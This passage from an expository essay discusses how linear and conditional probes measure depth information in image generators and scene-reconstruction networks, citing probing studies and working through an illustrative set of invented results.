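where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A layer of an image generator computes its activations from the noisy latent, the timestep and the prompt. The activations therefore can't contain more information about depth than those three inputs together.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* applies the theorem to the language model BERT and adds that if every sentence produces different activations, the activations contain exactly the same information as the sentence, because someone could in principle work backwards from the activations to the sentence. A probe that finds grammar in BERT has then only found grammar that was already in the sentence. The paper also recommends always using the most accurate probe available, because a weaker one underestimates the information in the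 activations.

However, the paper's own measurements show that a trained probe can fail to extract information that is present. The researchers compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's activations also reveal the word, so a perfect probe would do at least as well with BERT as with fastText. But the probes they trained recovered more about parts of speech from BERT in only five of eleven languages. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of learning from limited data, and suggest that future work should define and measure how easy information is to extract.

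Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer such a definition. Their example is an encrypted message, which contains the same information as the original for someone with unlimited computing power but is useless to an ordinary reader. They first fix a family of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and then define

usable information = lowest expected loss without the input − lowest expected loss with it

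The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the correct value. If a linear probe predicts the mean of a normal distribution with a variance of one half, the loss is the squared error plus a constant. The usable information is then R² times the variance of the labels, which equals R² when that variance is 1.

Processing can increase usable information. For example, suppose the input contains two numbers, each randomly 1 or −1, and a point is near if they are equal and far if they differ. The input determines which it is, but no weighted sum of the two numbers predicts it, so a linear probe gets an R² of 0. If the next layer multiplies the numbers, the product is 1 for near points and −1 for far ones, and a linear probe on that layer gets an R² of 1.

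Chen and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. If their labels are assumed to have a variance of 1, the usable information for a linear probe was about 0.29 in the VAE's activations and 0.78 in the U-Net's. The information argument is therefore correct, but the probe result still describes how well a weighted sum of the activations can recover depth.

A claim that depth can be predicted better from a layer than from the input is valid only for a stated kind of probe. The layer's advantage usually shrinks as probes become more powerful. With unlimited probe power and data, no layer would allow better predictions than the full input. "Depth emerges in layer 12" can therefore mean only that depth becomes easy to read there with the kind of probe used.

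Subtracting the input's score from the layer's can also be misleading, because a layer may discard what the input already provides. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, instead give one probe the baseline and the layer together, give another the baseline alone, and subtract the second score from the first. Suppose a point's position in the picture explains 40% of the variation in depth, and a layer has dropped position but encodes an unrelated 35%:

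| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Layer minus baseline | 0.35 − 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Layer and baseline together, minus baseline | 0.75 − 0.40 | 0.35 |

The layer seems to contribute nothing under the first comparison, while the second recovers its whole contribution. The choice of comparison also changed the results for the language model ELMo. Simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits of usable information about parts of speech in one layer and 0.16 in the next. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss was information that the word alone already supplied. A drop in depth scores toward the end of an image generator might have a similar cause.

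### Depth or cues to depth

A probe could also reach a high score by reading perspective, overlap, texture or blur, which all help to predict depth. Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024), in *DepthCues*, tested 20 vision models on six cues that people use:

| Cue | Task for the probe |
|---|---|
| Elevation | Find the horizon line |
| Light and shadow | Decide whether a shadow belongs to an object |
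| Occlusion | Decide whether something partly hides an object |
| Perspective | Find the main vanishing point |
| Size | Decide which of two objects is larger in reality |
| Texture gradient | Decide which of two patches on a textured surface is nearer |

The study used small nonlinear probes on frozen activations and chose the best layer on validation data. Depth Anything v2, which was trained on depth labels, came first overall, and both DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion were in the top five. No model did consistently well on all six tasks. The perspective test had only 150 images, so success rates on it have a standard error of up to four percentage points.

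Models that did well on the cue tasks also tended to estimate depth well. This doesn't show that their depth estimates rely on the cues, since a better model may do better at both. In a second experiment, Danier and colleagues retrained a model on the cue tasks and its depth estimation improved, which is more direct evidence. But the tasks don't separate cues from depth cleanly. The texture task is itself a question about depth, and a model can answer the size question by recognizing a bus and a bicycle.

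Every network has to infer depth in a single picture from cues of some kind, so relying on cues can't disqualify a network from representing depth. What matters is whether it combines them into one estimate. Suppose layer A keeps an estimate from texture and an estimate from shadows in two separate numbers, while layer B keeps one number that follows whichever cue is present. For a surface four metres away, they contain:

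| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Only texture indicates the distance | (4, 0) | 4 |
| Only shadows indicate the distance | (0, 4) | 4 |

A probe trained on ordinary pictures, where both cues are present, would do well on either layer, because it can average A's two numbers itself. A probe trained only on the texture scenes would put no weight on A's second number. On the shadow scenes, it would therefore read zero from layer A, but four metres from layer B. Chen and colleagues' pictures contain many cues at once, so their scores can't distinguish the two kinds of layer.

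*Beyond the Training Cameras* comes closest to this test, though it concerns viewing direction rather than depth. Ding found two directions in PixArt-α's activations that track the camera angle in scenes with spheres, then applied them to other scenes. When the spheres' colours varied, these activation directions accounted for 51% of the view-to-view variation, compared with 52% for directions fitted to the new scenes. For cylinders, the figures were 22% and 35%. Cylinders look quite different from spheres as the camera moves, so the model's code for camera angle seems to be partly shared between visual cues.

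Ding also explains why probes for cylinders failed outside the range of the training cameras. The visible top of a cylinder indicates the viewing direction within that range, but it also changes with the camera's height. The probes had apparently relied on this cue. Even a fully shared code would not rule out such a cue, because a cue that changes with the view in the same way in every scene would also produce a shared code.

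### Visible surfaces and the rest of the scene

A depth map leaves out everything behind the first surface. Where a chair two metres away blocks the view of a wall four metres away, the map records only the two metres. A generator could represent every visible distance correctly without representing the back of the chair or the part of the wall behind it.

A layered depth image records the first few surfaces along each line of sight, including hidden ones. Akola and Fouhey (2026), in *Zero-Shot Novel Depth Synthesis Using 3D Foundation Models Scene Representations*, tested whether two scene-reconstruction networks, VGGT and WorldMirror, contain this information. They expanded the last layer of the part of VGGT that outputs depth so that it predicts four surfaces instead of one, and trained only that layer.

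| Prediction | Absolute relative error | Within a factor of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the dataset | 0.319 | 56% |
| VGGT | 0.197 | 72% |
| WorldMirror | 0.167 | 79% |

Akola and Fouhey write that the probes halve the error of the dataset average. The WorldMirror probe comes close, with 48% lower error, but the VGGT probe's error is only 38% lower. Akola and Fouhey conclude that the networks contain knowledge of hidden structure, and their example pictures do show plausible surfaces behind the visible ones.

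The scores are weaker evidence, because they combine visible and hidden surfaces. Suppose half of the scored values belong to visible surfaces, the dataset-average map has the same error on both kinds, and the VGGT probe has an error of 0.05 on the visible ones. Its error on the hidden surfaces would then be 0.344, which is worse than the dataset average. If only a quarter of the values belonged to visible surfaces, the hidden error would be 0.246, which is better than the average. Separate scores for visible and hidden surfaces would settle whether the probe improves on the average for hidden ones.

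A good score on hidden surfaces should be compared with how well their depth can be guessed from the visible surfaces alone. For example, the distance to the part of a wall hidden behind a chair is easy to guess from the parts visible on either side. The probe is also less simple than the word "linear" suggests, because it uses features from a depth decoder that earlier training had already adapted to geometry.

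VGGT is not an image generator, and it was trained on several views of each scene. One view often shows surfaces that are hidden in another, so its result is weak evidence about networks trained on separate pictures. Researchers could run the same test on a generator using rendered scenes, where the position of every surface is known. They would train a linear probe on the frozen activations to predict only the second surface, and compare it with a predictor that receives the visible depth map. If the probe did better, the activations would contain information about hidden surfaces beyond what follows from the visible depth.

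Such a result would still not show that the generator represents a complete scene. The generator might correctly guess the wall behind a chair but represent the same chair differently from another side. In El Banani and colleagues' matching test, Stable Diffusion matched only 11% of points correctly across large changes of viewpoint, which gives some reason to expect this inconsistency. Failure on hidden surfaces would not weaken the evidence about visible depth.

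### Surface statistics or a model of the scene

Chen and colleagues presented their experiment as a test of whether image generators memorize superficial correlations between pixel values and words or learn an underlying model of the objects they draw. The question came from a similar dispute about language models.

Three findings support the view that Stable Diffusion models the scene: a weighted sum of its activations recovers depth, this works while the picture is still mostly noise, and editing the activations changes the layout. If the network had learned only correlations between words and pixels, there would be no obvious reason for these results. Sceptics can point to Sarkar and colleagues' classifiers, which recognized generated pictures from their lines and shadows. A network that worked from a consistent model of the scene should not draw two chairs lit from different directions.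 Sceptics can also point to Ding's edits, which changed the spheres' appearance but did not turn the view.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a scene model. The probe results are good evidence for one if it only has to contain some internal quantity that tracks distance, but not if it has to keep objects, light and viewpoint consistent with one another, because a depth probe can score well even when the generator does none of this.

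The probe evidence makes it unlikely that nothing inside the generator corresponds to distance, which is the simplest sceptical view. It doesn't rule out that the generator has learned statistical links between patterns in pictures and distance, but depth estimators learn such links too, and people still credit them with estimating depth. On balance, the results fit a generator that has a useful but imperfect map of visible depth and doesn't fully coordinate it with shadows, vanishing points and other views of the scene. This applies mainly to the older models that researchers have studied in detail.

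### Reading a set of results

The following invented results are for one layer and one denoising step of an image generator. The labels are relative inverse depth from an estimator unrelated to the generator, and all scores are for new generated pictures.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | R² = 0.74 |
| Linear probe on the noisy latent, including surrounding positions | R² = 0.28 |
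| Linear probe on a copy with random weights | R² = 0.12 |
| Same average depth map for every picture | R² = 0.35 |
| Edit along the probe's direction, requesting twice the distance | Object shrinks to 70% of its height |
| Edit of the same size in a random direction | Object shrinks to 97% of its height |

The first line supports the claim that a weighted sum of the activations predicts the estimator's relative depth for visible surfaces. It doesn't support a claim about depth in metres, and some of the agreement may come from the probe having learned the estimator's errors.

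From the second line, we also learn that the generator's processing makes depth much easier to read with a linear probe. The third shows that this improvement depends on what the generator learned in training.

The average depth map alone has an R² of 0.35, so a good part of the probe's 0.74 could come from the usual layout of pictures. Measured against that map, the probe's R² is 1 − 0.26 / 0.65, or 0.60. The activations therefore also contain information about how depth differs from one picture to another.

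The edit should have halved the object's height, but it reduced it only to 70% of the original. If the object's real size is unchanged, it is now 1.43 times as far away, so it moved a little less than half of the requested extra distance. The random edit had almost no effect. If people who don't know which edit was made also judge that the object is intact and farther away, the result is good evidence that later layers respond to this direction as depth. The shortfall could mean that the probe found only an approximate direction or that later layers partly restored the original distance.

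The strongest claim is then that, at this layer and step, a linear probe can read the relative depth of visible surfaces beyond what position explains, that this is a result of training, and that the generator partly uses this information to set object size. None of the six lines concerns hidden surfaces, other viewpoints or the consistency of shadows.

The conclusion would change if any one of these results were different. If the latent had also scored 0.70, the generator would mostly be preserving depth that was already easy to read from the latent. If the average map had scored 0.70, the R² beyond position would be only 0.13, and the probe would mainly have learned the usual layout. If the random edit had also shrunk the object to 70%, the evidence would no longer support the claim that the generator uses depth, but depth would still be readable.
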